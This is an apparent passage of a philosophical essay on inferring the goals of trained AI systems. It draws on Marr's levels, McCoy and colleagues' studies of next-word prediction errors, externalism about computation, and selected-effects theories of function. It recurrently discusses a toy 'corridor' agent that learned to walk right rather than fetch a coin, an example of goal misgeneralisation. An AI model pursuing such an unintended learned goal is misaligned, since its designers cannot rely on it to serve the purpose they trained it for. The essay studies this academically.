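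Behaviour that looks like a mistake can also turn out to be sensible if we assume a different goal. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The logically correct choice is to turn the A and the 7, but many people turn the A and the 2. Oaksford and Chater suppose that people are trying to gain information about the rule, and that the things rules mention are usually rare. On these assumptions, people can expect to learn more from the 2 than from the 7. Similarly, someone who suspects that an unusual dish makes people ill learns more by asking ill people what they ate than by asking healthy people. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford see such analyses as a radical reinterpretation of experiments on human reasoning.

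Critics call these analyses just-so stories. Zednik reports that when the optimum doesn't match the data, researchers often adjust the assumed environment until it does. This weakens the claim that the optimum explains the behaviour, though some defend it as an efficient way to find a good mathematical description.

The best reply is to measure the environment separately. According to OECS, Anderson and Schooler counted how often words recur in *New York Times* headlines and found patterns similar to those the memory model had assumed. Researchers later used larger collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments to revise the model and make precise predictions for new experiments. Researchers can sometimes measure limits separately too. In one study, how precisely people moved in simple tasks predicted how they would play a fast video game.

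Such measurements give the method an empirical basis, but they do not measure the goal. The memory research assumes that people want to recall useful things, which seems harmless. In the corridor, however, the goal itself is in dispute, and theorems on inverse reinforcement learning set formal limits on recovering it from behaviour.

Rational analysis also differs from Marr's project in which function it describes. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr wanted to describe the function that a system actually computes, even if in idealised form. Bayesian modellers, who use probability theory to derive optimal solutions, describe the function that the system should compute and assume that it comes close. A training objective is closer to the Bayesian kind of description, because it defines what would count as doing well.

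### Putting the training objective at the top

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's levels to AI systems in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. At the computational level, they explain human behaviour by the best solutions to environmental pressures, and the behaviour of AI systems by the training objective. They argue that the training objective is a firm starting point because people define it explicitly and understand it well, while the inside of a large network is obscure.

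But a training objective is a formula, whereas the environmental pressure on an organism depends on the world it lives in. The corridor's two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for cell 5, are different formulas, yet they put the same pressure on the agent during training.

An earlier application of Marr's levels shows how easily the meaning of "goal" can shift. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) say that the goal of DQN, an algorithm that researchers used to train agents on Atari games, is to maximise reward. They say that the goal of a hospital tool that predicts when patients will get worse is to improve patient outcomes. The first goal is a training objective. The second is the designers' purpose, since a network trained on records to predict deterioration is not normally scored on whether patients recover. Hamrick and Mohamed expect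 and welcome disagreement with their classifications, because the levels are meant to expose hidden assumptions.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) use a fuller description in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They adapt Anderson's goal, environment and computational limits to machine learning, where these become the training task, the training distribution and the model's architecture, respectively. A standard language model has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Internet text using a particular kind of neural network. This describes the problem that shaped the model, including the conditions under which the model had to solve it.

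### What next-word prediction predicted

McCoy and colleagues used the description to predict mistakes. They reasoned that a model answers a question by finding the most probable continuation of the text in front of it. By Bayes' rule, that means finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common that output is as text, regardless of the input.

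One of their tests uses the rot-13 cipher, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor, the likelihood, should be zero for every other output, and the second should make no difference. A network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose a model gives the right word, "chanted", a likelihood of 0.9 and the wrong word, "changed", a likelihood of 0.1, but "changed" is 20 times as probable in that sentence. Multiplying the two factors gives relative scores of 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model answers "changed". GPT-4 made this substitution when decoding a message in which people's names were "chanted for security reasons".

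The analysis gave three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text and when the task is common on the Internet. They should also sometimes do better when the input is probable text, though by less. McCoy and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. For sentence tasks, they took probable sentences from a news service, made less probable versions by having another model replace some of the words, and made improbable ones by shuffling the words in those versions. All the models could reliably spell their own tokens, so the failures were not due to an inability to spell.

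GPT-4, now long out of date, decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. When it had to swap each article with the word before it, its accuracy ranged from 2% to 83%. According to Ku and colleagues, it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

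The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the Internet, and fewer than 3% for every other shift. On one rare cipher, it answered with a passage from *Hamlet*. It was also much better at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. The probability of the input had little effect, as predicted, except when models had to recall the birthdays of public figures, which they could not work out from the name.

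In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same team, McCoy, Yao and colleagues, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. It did far better than the earlier models on many tasks, and performed about equally well on the common and rare versions. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks were harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i". In forming acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second, rarer task.

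### Whether the errors reveal a goal

These results support using training objectives to predict behaviour. McCoy and colleagues based their predictions on how the models were trained, and found weaknesses that ordinary tests of useful skills might have missed. Describing the models as assistants built to answer questions would not have led anyone to compare how they handle 29 and 30.

GPT-4's errors do not support the conclusion that its real goal was to predict the next word and that answering questions was secondary. If a text contains a coded message followed by its decoding, a perfect next-word predictor gives the correct decoding, however odd the sentence. In McCoy and colleagues' analysis, the general probability of the output affects a deterministic task only because the model's estimates are imperfect. "Changed" was therefore a mistake by the standard of next-word prediction as well.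 It shows how training had shaped the model's guesses, and it would be strange to explain it by saying that the model was successfully pursuing a different goal.

McCoy and colleagues make a similar distinction with an example from biology. The basic body plan of mammals evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why humans get back pain, even though people with back pain are not trying to walk on four legs. They also grant that other training objectives could have produced the same effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks.

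Most language models are also trained on more than one objective. After next-word prediction, developers usually train a model to follow instructions, and they also trained o1-preview on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning. McCoy and colleagues conclude from their study of o1-preview that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation applied to a system. This is good advice for predicting errors, but it leaves anyone trying to infer the model's goal from its training with several objectives and no rule for combining them.

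The same output can be an error or a success depending on the problem we think the system is solving. Ku and colleagues report that the probabilities GPT-4 gave for related events did not add up as the laws of probability require, and that the deviations resembled those in human judgements. These are errors if the problem is to give coherent estimates, but some may be correct predictions of human confusion if the problem is to predict what people write.

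In *Surprisal Theory*, the surprisal of a word is −log P(word | preceding words), and researchers use values from language models to study how people process sentences. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) argues that these values do not amount to a theory at Marr's computational level. Such a theory would have to state the computation's goal and explain why it is appropriate, and researchers would first have to understand what the model's transformation from input to output encodes. Choosing which computation to describe can also be a problem, because we can often interpret one physical system as performing many different computations, as Wolpert and Korbel (2025) point out in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*

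The method that predicted GPT-4's mistakes would have worked in the corridor too. A fixed habit of going right is probably easier to learn than a rule for finding coins, so someone who knew that the coin never moved in training could have predicted that the agent would walk to the empty cell. That prediction would have been right whatever the agent's internal workings. It would also have depended more on the corridor than on the reward, because if the coin had changed ends between episodes, training with the same reward function would have favoured an agent that checked where the coin was.

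## The same mechanism in different surroundings

Nobody disputes that surroundings can shape an agent while it is learning, as the corridor did. *Externalism about computation* is the stronger claim that what a finished mechanism computes depends partly on facts outside it, so two physically identical mechanisms could compute different things. If the same is true of goals, moving a trained agent could change its objective without changing any of its parameters.

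### A device with three voltages

A simple argument for externalism uses logic gates, which take two binary digits and output one. An AND-gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR-gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an XOR-gate outputs 1 if exactly one is. Real gates handle voltages, so anyone who calls a circuit an AND-gate has to say which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1.

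In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir describes a device with two gates that receive the same pair of inputs. Both gates distinguish low voltages (under 2.5 volts), middle ones (2.5 to 5) and high ones (5 to 10). The table shows the gates' outputs and two ways of turning the voltages into digits. The order of the inputs makes no difference.

| Inputs | Gate A | Gate B | Digits if 1 starts at 2.5 volts | Digits if 1 starts at 5 volts |
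|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| low, middle | middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1, 1 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1, 1 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| low, high | middle | high | 0, 1 → 1, 1 | 0, 1 → 0, 1 |
| middle, high | middle | high | 1, 1 → 1, 1 | 0, 1 → 0, 1 |
| high, high | high | middle | 1, 1 → 1, 1 | 1, 1 → 1, 0 |

With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, both gates are OR-gates. With the cut-off at 5 volts, gate A is an AND-gate and gate B is an XOR-gate. The choice of cut-off affects what we can use the device for. If we read the two outputs as a binary number, the 5-volt cut-off makes the device an adder, since 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for 2. The device isn't an adder with the 2.5-volt cut-off, because 1 and 1 give 11, which is binary for 3.

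Harbecke and Shagrir's *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* describes how the philosopher Mark Sprevak gets a similar result from a gate with only two voltages. The gate emits 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, it is an AND-gate. If 0 volts stands for 1 instead, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it is an OR-gate. Both interpretations group the voltages in the same way and differ only in which group is labelled 1 and which 0.

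Shagrir uses such cases to argue for externalism. One physical system can implement several logical structures at once, but cognitive scientists describe it by just one, the structure that underlies the task they are explaining. Nothing in the circuits or neurons determines which structure that is. Shagrir proposes that the content of the system's states, meaning what they stand for, determines it.

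The claim that only one structure counts is the step most open to challenge. Shagrir defends it by imagining two people, Mary and Paul, who judge depth in the same way. One of Mary's neurons has three stable levels of activity, while Paul's equivalent neuron has two, so her visual system implements an extra structure. If every structure counted, vision scientists would have to classify Mary and Paul differently, and because no two brains are exactly alike, they could hardly generalise across people.

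This shows why scientists have to select a structure, but not that the system computes only the selected one. Shagrir replies that the selection is not up to the observer. We can choose whether to study how the visual system works out depth, but it works out depth whether or not we study it. That is plausible for a visual system. But a three-voltage device lying in a drawer has no task, so nothing makes it an adder rather than a pair of OR-gates.

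### Does everything then compute everything?

If moving a cut-off can turn an OR-gate into an AND-gate, perhaps a suitable labelling can make any system implement any computation. Shagrir reports in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program. If they are right, we learn nothing about a brain or an agent by saying that it computes something.

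A definition in Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, shows where the trouble comes from. Let P be the rule that takes each physical state c of a system to the state that follows it, and let I be a labelling that assigns digits, or anything else, to those states. The system computes the function F if, for every c,

I(P(c)) = F(I(c))

The condition is that we get the same answer whether we let the system run and then read the label, or read the label first and then apply F. Suppose the three-voltage device receives 3 volts and 7 volts, and emits a middle voltage and a high one. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, both inputs and both outputs are 1, as they would be for two OR-gates. With the cut-off at 5 volts, the inputs are 0 and 1 and so are the outputs, as they would be for AND and XOR. Both labellings meet the condition, each with its own F. Morton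 points out that if we put no limits on the labelling or on what counts as a transition, every system computes every function.

This freedom makes it easy to cheat. When a stone warms in the sun, we could label its temperature at noon "inputs 1 and 1" and its temperature at one o'clock "output 1", and claim that it has computed AND. But we had to work out the answer ourselves to choose the labels, and we can't use them to predict the stone's output for the inputs 1 and 0. Most accounts of computation therefore add conditions, such as requiring the labelling to hold even for inputs the system never receives.

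With conditions like these, the three-voltage device computes several things but not everything. Neither of its gates can be a NAND-gate, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, and so turns two equal digits into the opposite digit. In this device, two low voltages always produce a low voltage, so if a voltage stands for the same digit as input and as output, two equal digits will sometimes produce that same digit. But externalism needs only the claim that some systems implement more than one structure.

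A milder version of the problem remains. Water comes out of a mixer tap if it flows in from either pipe, so the tap implements an OR-gate. Harbecke and Shagrir think that implementing a structure can't be enough for computing, since otherwise taps and hurricanes would be computers. Some philosophers accept that very many things compute. They can then reject externalism, because a device's circuits alone determine all the structures it implements, and its surroundings determine only which of those structures helps to explain a particular job. They still need the surroundings to explain why we call the three-voltage device an adder.

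### How far out the surroundings reach

Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that we may have to look outside a mechanism to find out what it computes, but thinks we don't have to look far. It is enough to look at the sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a nervous system, or at devices such as the keyboard and screen for a computer. Piccinini compares this with studying a plant, which absorbs and emits many kinds of radiation. We have to see which frequencies set off photosynthesis to know which kinds matter. Similarly, if we wire gate A to a lamp that lights only above 5 volts, the 5-volt cut-off matters, whatever the lamp is for.

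Harbecke and Shagrir answer with the case of an aircraft marshaller, who directs pilots with arm signals. The control tower sends beeps to the marshaller's headphones, and the marshaller raises one arm for a beep in one ear and both arms for a beep in both. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when they see two raised arms, and assume that a marshaller with one arm up is stretching or getting ready. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots take one or two raised arms as a warning that a wheel is not properly out, and lift off again.

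According to Harbecke and Shagrir, the marshaller computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier. The difference comes from what the pilots do, since the immediate inputs and outputs (the beeps and the arm movements) are the same in both places.

One could reply that in both places the marshaller raises as many arms as there are beeps, and the pilots then apply different rules to the number of arms. Harbecke and Shagrir could say that AND, not a count of arms, explains how the airport moves its planes. But the marshaller and the pilots produce that result together, and it is unclear why we should credit the computation to the marshaller alone. The example shows that the wider world determines what a raised arm is useful for, and Piccinini can accept that.

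A variation on the case is a stronger objection to Piccinini. Suppose the marshaller sits in the tower and presses buttons that raise the arms of a robot on the runway, while two colleagues whisper "beep". Harbecke and Shagrir find it plausible that the marshaller computes the same function as before, although the immediate inputs and outputs are now whispers and button presses. They conclude that an explanation of what a system computes must mention its surroundings but can often leave out how the system is connected to them. Marr, for example, cited facts about objects to justify calling zero-crossings "edges", without describing how light gets from the objects to the eye.

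A recent exchange asks what kind of external fact could determine what a mechanism computes. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a gate that connects two touch sensors to a robot arm in two different arrangements. The gate emits a high voltage if at least one input is high. In the first arrangement, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the second, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. OR explains the arm's movements in the first arrangement, and AND explains them in the second. Shagrir thinks the difference depends on what the voltages represent.

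Frances Egan, the philosopher who takes Marr's computational level to specify only a mathematical function, disagrees. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan grants that facts outside the gate affect how it reacts, but argues that they are facts about causes rather than meanings. Egan thinks that once we have specified what the gate does with each voltage, we have fully specified its computation without appealing to meanings. This seems right about the arm, because an engineer could work out its movements from a wiring diagram without asking what any voltage means. But part of that diagram lies outside the gate, so an externalist could accept Egan's point about meaning and still hold that the gate's surroundings determine whether AND or OR is the useful description.

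### Shadows, cracks and a transplanted module

The debate about surroundings began with perception. Tyler Burge imagined a person, named Sebastian in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* (Farkas, 2003), who often sees small shadows on a coloured surface. Cracks of the same size look just like the shadows, and he sometimes mistakes a crack for a shadow. He never tells the two apart, and would not try to by touch. In an alternative world, odd optical laws make such shadows invisible, but cracks are plentiful. Whenever Sebastian sees a shadow in our world, his counterpart sees a crack, and exactly the same things happen in their eyes and brains. Burge holds that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow and his counterpart that of a crack.

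Burge thought that Marr's theory of vision supported this conclusion. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, Egan (1991) describes Burge's argument that Marr's theory identifies visual states partly by what normally causes them. If different things had regularly caused the same events in the eyes and brain, those events would have carried different information, and the theory would have to classify them differently, although nothing inside the person had changed.

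Farkas replies that Sebastian and his counterpart share one concept, which covers both shadows and cracks. Farkas calls it "crackdow", a word borrowed from the philosopher Gabriel Segal. Suppose all the cracks you had seen were less than half a centimetre deep. You would still call a deeper one a crack, and it would be strange to insist that your concept excluded it. The examples from which we learn a concept share countless accidental features; they may all have been cold, or recent. If such features became part of the concept, our concepts would be much narrower than we realise.

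This is a good objection to inferring a goal from a training environment. The coin was always in cell 5 when the corridor agent was trained, but that does not show that the agent's target, if it has one, is "a coin in cell 5". Farkas looks instead at which differences matter to the person. The coin's position doesn't matter to the corridor agent, which goes right wherever the coin is.

Martin Davies moved the problem from whole people to parts of them, in a case that Egan (1992) discusses in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*. One module of the visual system works out depth by stereo vision. Another creature has a physically identical module in its auditory system that works out properties of sounds. If we swapped the modules, each would do exactly what the other had done, and neither creature would notice. Davies thinks the two modules still perform different computations,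 because one is about depth and the other about sound.

Egan thinks the two mechanisms perform the same computation, because both compute the same mathematical function by the same steps. Only the interpretation of their inputs and outputs differs. On this view, the interpretation helps us understand the theory but isn't part of it, like the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's picture of Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes. We need an interpretation to understand how the calculation amounts to vision, but an interpretation that fits one environment may be useless in another.

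Egan's view explains failure well. Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object are enough to determine its shape, if the points do not all lie in one plane. A module that assumes objects are rigid will therefore usually get shapes right in a world like ours. In a world of rubbery objects, it would perform the same calculation and often get them wrong. We can call this a failure only if we take the module to be calculating the same thing in both worlds.

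Shagrir agrees with Egan about Davies's case but thinks both Egan and Davies overlooked another. Suppose that in the visual system, a neuron's activity falls between 0 and 5 millivolts for one kind of light and between 5 and 10 for another. In the auditory system, the boundary between two kinds of sound lies at 2.5 millivolts. The same module could then contain AND-gates when it handles light and OR-gates when it handles sound, just as the three-voltage device can. The gates differ because the things detected fall into classes differently, not merely because sound has replaced light.

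Morton agrees with Burge that if a mechanism works in a new environment, and a new interpretation explains its success, we may have good reason to give it a different computational theory. But he adds that, within one theory, two states can differ in content only if they also differ physically. Otherwise we could explain every success of the visual system just by adjusting the content of its states until they were true. We could also deny that the corridor agent ever fails, by saying that it wants a coin when it finds one and the right-hand end when it doesn't.

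### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) discusses a simpler mechanism, the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Dennett calls it a "two-bitser", after the slang term for a quarter. When it accepts a coin, it goes into a state that we can loosely translate as "this is a US quarter". Some metal slugs put it into the same state. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who build, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters and nothing else.

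Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboa coins that American mints had struck from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not tell the two apart. If somebody installs a two-bitser in a Panamanian drinks machine, quarters, quarter-balboas and good slugs will still set it off. But now it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

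According to Dennett, whether the device's job changes when it moves to Panama depends on how it got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance in Panama is already correct, even if nobody reset its counter, which still shows more than 1.4 million coins from its years in America. If somebody sent it by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and its job changes only when people notice that it is useful and put it to work. Dennett follows Ruth Millikan, who holds that a thing's function depends on what it was selected for.

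All this concerns what the device should do. A technician who wants to know which coins will set it off can use the same list in both countries without knowing anything about the franchise.

Dennett expects most philosophers to accept this account of the two-bitser, since they already think artefacts get their meaning from us, but not to accept the same account of people. In his example, Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and sees one. Many philosophers think there must be a fact about whether Jones believes it is a horse or believes it is a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, any more than there is for the two-bitser when it arrives in Panama by accident. If he is right, we can't expect to settle every question about a trained agent's objective by examining its internals more closely.

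### Identical weights in two places

In a thought experiment, two robots run copies of the corridor agent's frozen parameters. One works in a museum, where a coin always lies in cell 5 and the staff want it fetched. The other works in a warehouse, where cell 5 has a brass button that opens a door. The warehouse robot's camera registers the button as a coin. Both robots start in cell 3, receive the reading (3, 5), take two steps right and touch whatever is there.

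The owners plainly use them for different jobs. To conclude that the robots themselves have different objectives, we would need four further premises:

1. The robot has an internal state that stands for a target and helps cause its choices.
2. What that state stands for depends partly on the robot's surroundings, and the difference between a coin and a button is enough to change it.
3. The surroundings that count are the present ones, rather than those in which the agent learned.
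4. The robot's objective is whatever that state stands for.

The premise about an internal state is false if the agent only follows a list of moves. Computing a function is not enough to make it true, since the three-voltage device can add without having addition as its objective.

If there is such a state, externalism about computation alone does not make the objectives differ. For Shagrir, replacing coins with buttons would leave the computation unchanged, because the robots' readings divide up in the same way at both sites. The argument depends on externalism about content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines this as the view that having certain mental states requires being related to the environment in the right way. According to the encyclopedia, desires have content, as beliefs do, so an externalist could extend Burge's argument from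 what Sebastian sees to what an agent wants. Farkas would reply that both robots have the same target, which covers both coins and buttons.

The premise about present surroundings is hard to defend for a robot on its first day. Both copies learned in the same corridor, with the same coin. If the place where an agent learned determines its objective, the two robots share one, and the robot in the warehouse has mistaken a button for a coin. The two-bitser's job could change at once because a new owner selected it for new work, but that doesn't settle whether an owner's choice can change a robot's objective.

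The last premise also rules out other ways of fixing an objective. Someone who equates a robot's objective with its owners' purpose can say straight away that the robots' objectives differ, but only in the sense that the robots are judged by different standards.

Suppose all four premises are true and somebody swaps the robots overnight. Once each robot has settled into its new surroundings, it has the objective the other had. Nobody at the museum or the warehouse could discover this by watching, because each robot would do exactly what the other would have done in its place.

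## Learning history as the source of goals

If the museum robot and the warehouse robot share an objective because they learned in the same corridor, the objective must come from their learning. The *selected-effects* theory of function describes how a history could supply an objective. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and so helps explain why animals have hearts today. On this theory, pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Applied to learning, the theory implies that a behaviour's function is to produce whatever outcome caused it to be reinforced.

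The theory provides a standard of failure that does not depend on a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer can. Similarly, the corridor agent could have the function of touching coins even in an episode where it touches none.

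In an early version from the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This definition counts too much as a function, as the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed by imagining a leaking gas hose whose fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak lasts because of its effect, but poisoning people isn't its function. Later versions usually require a process of selection or learning. Training looks like such a process, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats a language model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, as encoding the functions for which training selected the model.

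### From a reinforced habit to a desire

The philosopher Fred Dretske used learning to distinguish actions from other outputs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's three conditions for an output to be an action:

- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
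- It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things as it explores, and the red pellets taste good. Its visual system goes into a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, and the reward builds a connection between that state and pecking. Dretske holds that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it thinks one is in front of it. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but it did not learn the connection. Dennett asked why learning should matter here, when evolution or a designer could have made the same connection. Butlin admits there is more to say, but points out that if the connection did not have to be learned, plants and thermostats would count as agents.

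Dretske's conditions concern what the bird takes to be in front of it, not what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of this literature is about belief-like states. David Papineau's theory instead begins with desires. He holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour the ability to form that desire. By analogy, if a trained agent has a state that works like a desire, the agent's goal is the outcome that led training to keep that state.

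Some desires are too new to have a history, such as the encyclopedia's example of wanting to dance round a magnolia tree under bright stars with two carrots for horns. Papineau can reply that such a desire combines concepts that got their content earlier. A history-based account of a trained agent's goals would need a similar reply for cases where a user asks the agent for something that never came up in training.

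Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses a signal. When a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms. She also holds that a mechanism can pass functions to its products. An octopus has mechanisms for camouflage, so the pattern on its skin has the function of hiding it against the rock it is sitting on, even if no octopus has sat there before. Learning mechanisms can give functions to new behaviour in the same way.

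Nicholas Shea thinks that learning can create functions directly, whatever the learning mechanism evolved to do. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile. Shea defines a *task function* as an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different external circumstances. Second, either somebody designed the system to produce the outcome, or the outcome persists because of natural selection, learning from feedback or its contribution to the organism's survival. When a chickadee can reach its hidden food from many starting points, reaching the food meets both conditions, because earlier meals kept the bird alive and reinforced the habit.

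In the corridor, the two conditions favour different outcomes. Touching the coin brought the reward, so learning stabilised that outcome most directly. But reaching the right-hand end is more robust, because the agent does so wherever the coin is and touches a coin only if there is one in cell 5. Shea treats robustness as a matter of degree, so the agent may have a weak task function of touching coins.

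### Actions that pay off later

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training program supplied the correct label and adjusted the network to make that label more probable. A pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the network learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurred. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. It has a function, as a heart does, but it does not seem to pursue anything.

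According to Butlin, AlexNet cannot learn from the later effects of its outputs. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the right answer for the current input and the system's answer does not affect the next input. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, so an action that brings no reward now may be the only way to get a large reward later.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with the Atari player DQN, which learned by a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate in the direction of the error

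R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action that looks best there.

Suppose the corridor agent learns this way, with γ at 0.9, all estimates starting at 0, and each update adding half the error to the estimate. In its first episode, it happens to go right twice from cell 3. The first step earns nothing and leads to a state where all estimates are still 0, so the error is 0. The second step touches the coin, so the error is 1, and the estimate for going right from cell 4 rises to 0.5. In the next episode, going right from cell 3 still earns nothing, but the error is now 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the estimate rises to 0.225. The agent now favours stepping into cell 4 because it can reach the coin from there.

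On Butlin's definition, a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce outputs selectively, through a process that is sensitive to their *instrumental value*. The process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and promotes some form of feedback over whole episodes. Q-learning does this by passing credit for rewards back to earlier outputs. Other methods use a learned model of the environment to look ahead. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that do this may act for reasons.

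Butlin's definition has several consequences:

- An agent with frozen parameters still has goals, because its past learning explains what it does.
- A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally has no goals, because its choices do not change the situation it faces.
- A network that learned by supervised learning to copy the corridor agent's moves has no goals either, even if it makes the same move in every state. Later reward explains how its training examples came about, but its own learning was not sensitive to later reward.

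The copying network shows how much the definition depends on the past. The two networks came about differently, and Butlin's account explains how. But learning that only one of them has a goal would not help anyone predict what either would do with the coin in cell 1.

The definition also does little to identify which goal a system has. Reinforcement learning promotes reward, so the corridor agent's goal would be reward, even if the agent only follows a list of moves. Butlin makes clear that this is not the kind of goal a person has in mind when acting, so calling reward the agent's goal is compatible with Turner's view that trained agents do not generally seek reward.

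### A language model trained twice

Language models usually learn by both methods, starting with predicting text. After each guess, the training program supplies the actual next word, so the guess doesn't affect what the model reads next. Butlin concludes that a model such as GPT-3, which had only this training, has no goals. When people use GPT-3 to write a paragraph, its words become part of its input, but training never made a word more probable because of what the model could write after it.

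OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with human judgements of its replies as the feedback. Whether such training creates goals in Butlin's sense depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, the opening of a reply affects the model's input for the rest, and training on a score for the whole reply can favour openings that lead to good continuations. If the whole reply is one output and the exchange ends there, the model is like the system choosing between slot machines. The second reading is plausible, since Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system.

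A model that uses software tools is a clearer case. It can search the web and read the results, so its later inputs depend on the outcomes of its earlier actions, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks could then favour a search because of how the model used the results.

Human feedback may also change what a model's states are about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that histories of selection and learning give internal states functions, which is why those states can be wrong about the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they seem to doubt that prediction alone gives a model functions that involve the world, and suggest that feedback training could, because it requires the model to align its outputs with how things are.

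Suppose a model completes "The coin is in cell" with "5". In the prediction stage, learning reinforces "5" because it came next in the training text. A person who had checked the corridor would approve of "5" because the coin is there. But the coin's location would then affect the model through the person's approval, so we could also say that the model's function is to win approval.

### The frog and the pellet

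Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small dark object moves past. Such objects are often flies, and flies are food, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. The function of the internal state that triggers the tongue could be to detect flies, food or small dark moving things. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake on the first two descriptions but not on the third.

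Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that the selected-effects theory rules out pellets, since catching them never helped a frog. Jerry Fodor objected that the theory cannot rule out much else. If the flies in a frog's habitat are exactly the small dark moving things, then catching flies and catching small dark moving things help the frog equally. The standard reply is that selection favours a trait *for* an effect only if the effect helped cause the selection. For example, hearts have always both pumped and thumped, but they were selected for pumping because only pumping kept animals alive.

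That reply is useful in the corridor case. If the reward program checks only the cell number, touching the coin is a side effect, like the heart's thumping. Anyone who knows the code can then rule out the coin as the agent's goal, even though a program that checked for the coin would have produced an identical agent.

If the program does check for the coin, several candidates remain, because the agent touched the coin *by* reaching cell 5. The philosopher Karen Neander pointed out that the frog's candidates form a similar chain. The frog responds to small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food, and every link helped cause the selection.

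| What the frog's state could be for | Snapping at a pellet | What the agent's habit could be for | Walking to an empty cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving things | Success | The right-hand end | Success |
| Flies | Error | The coin | Error |
| Food | Error | Reward | Error |

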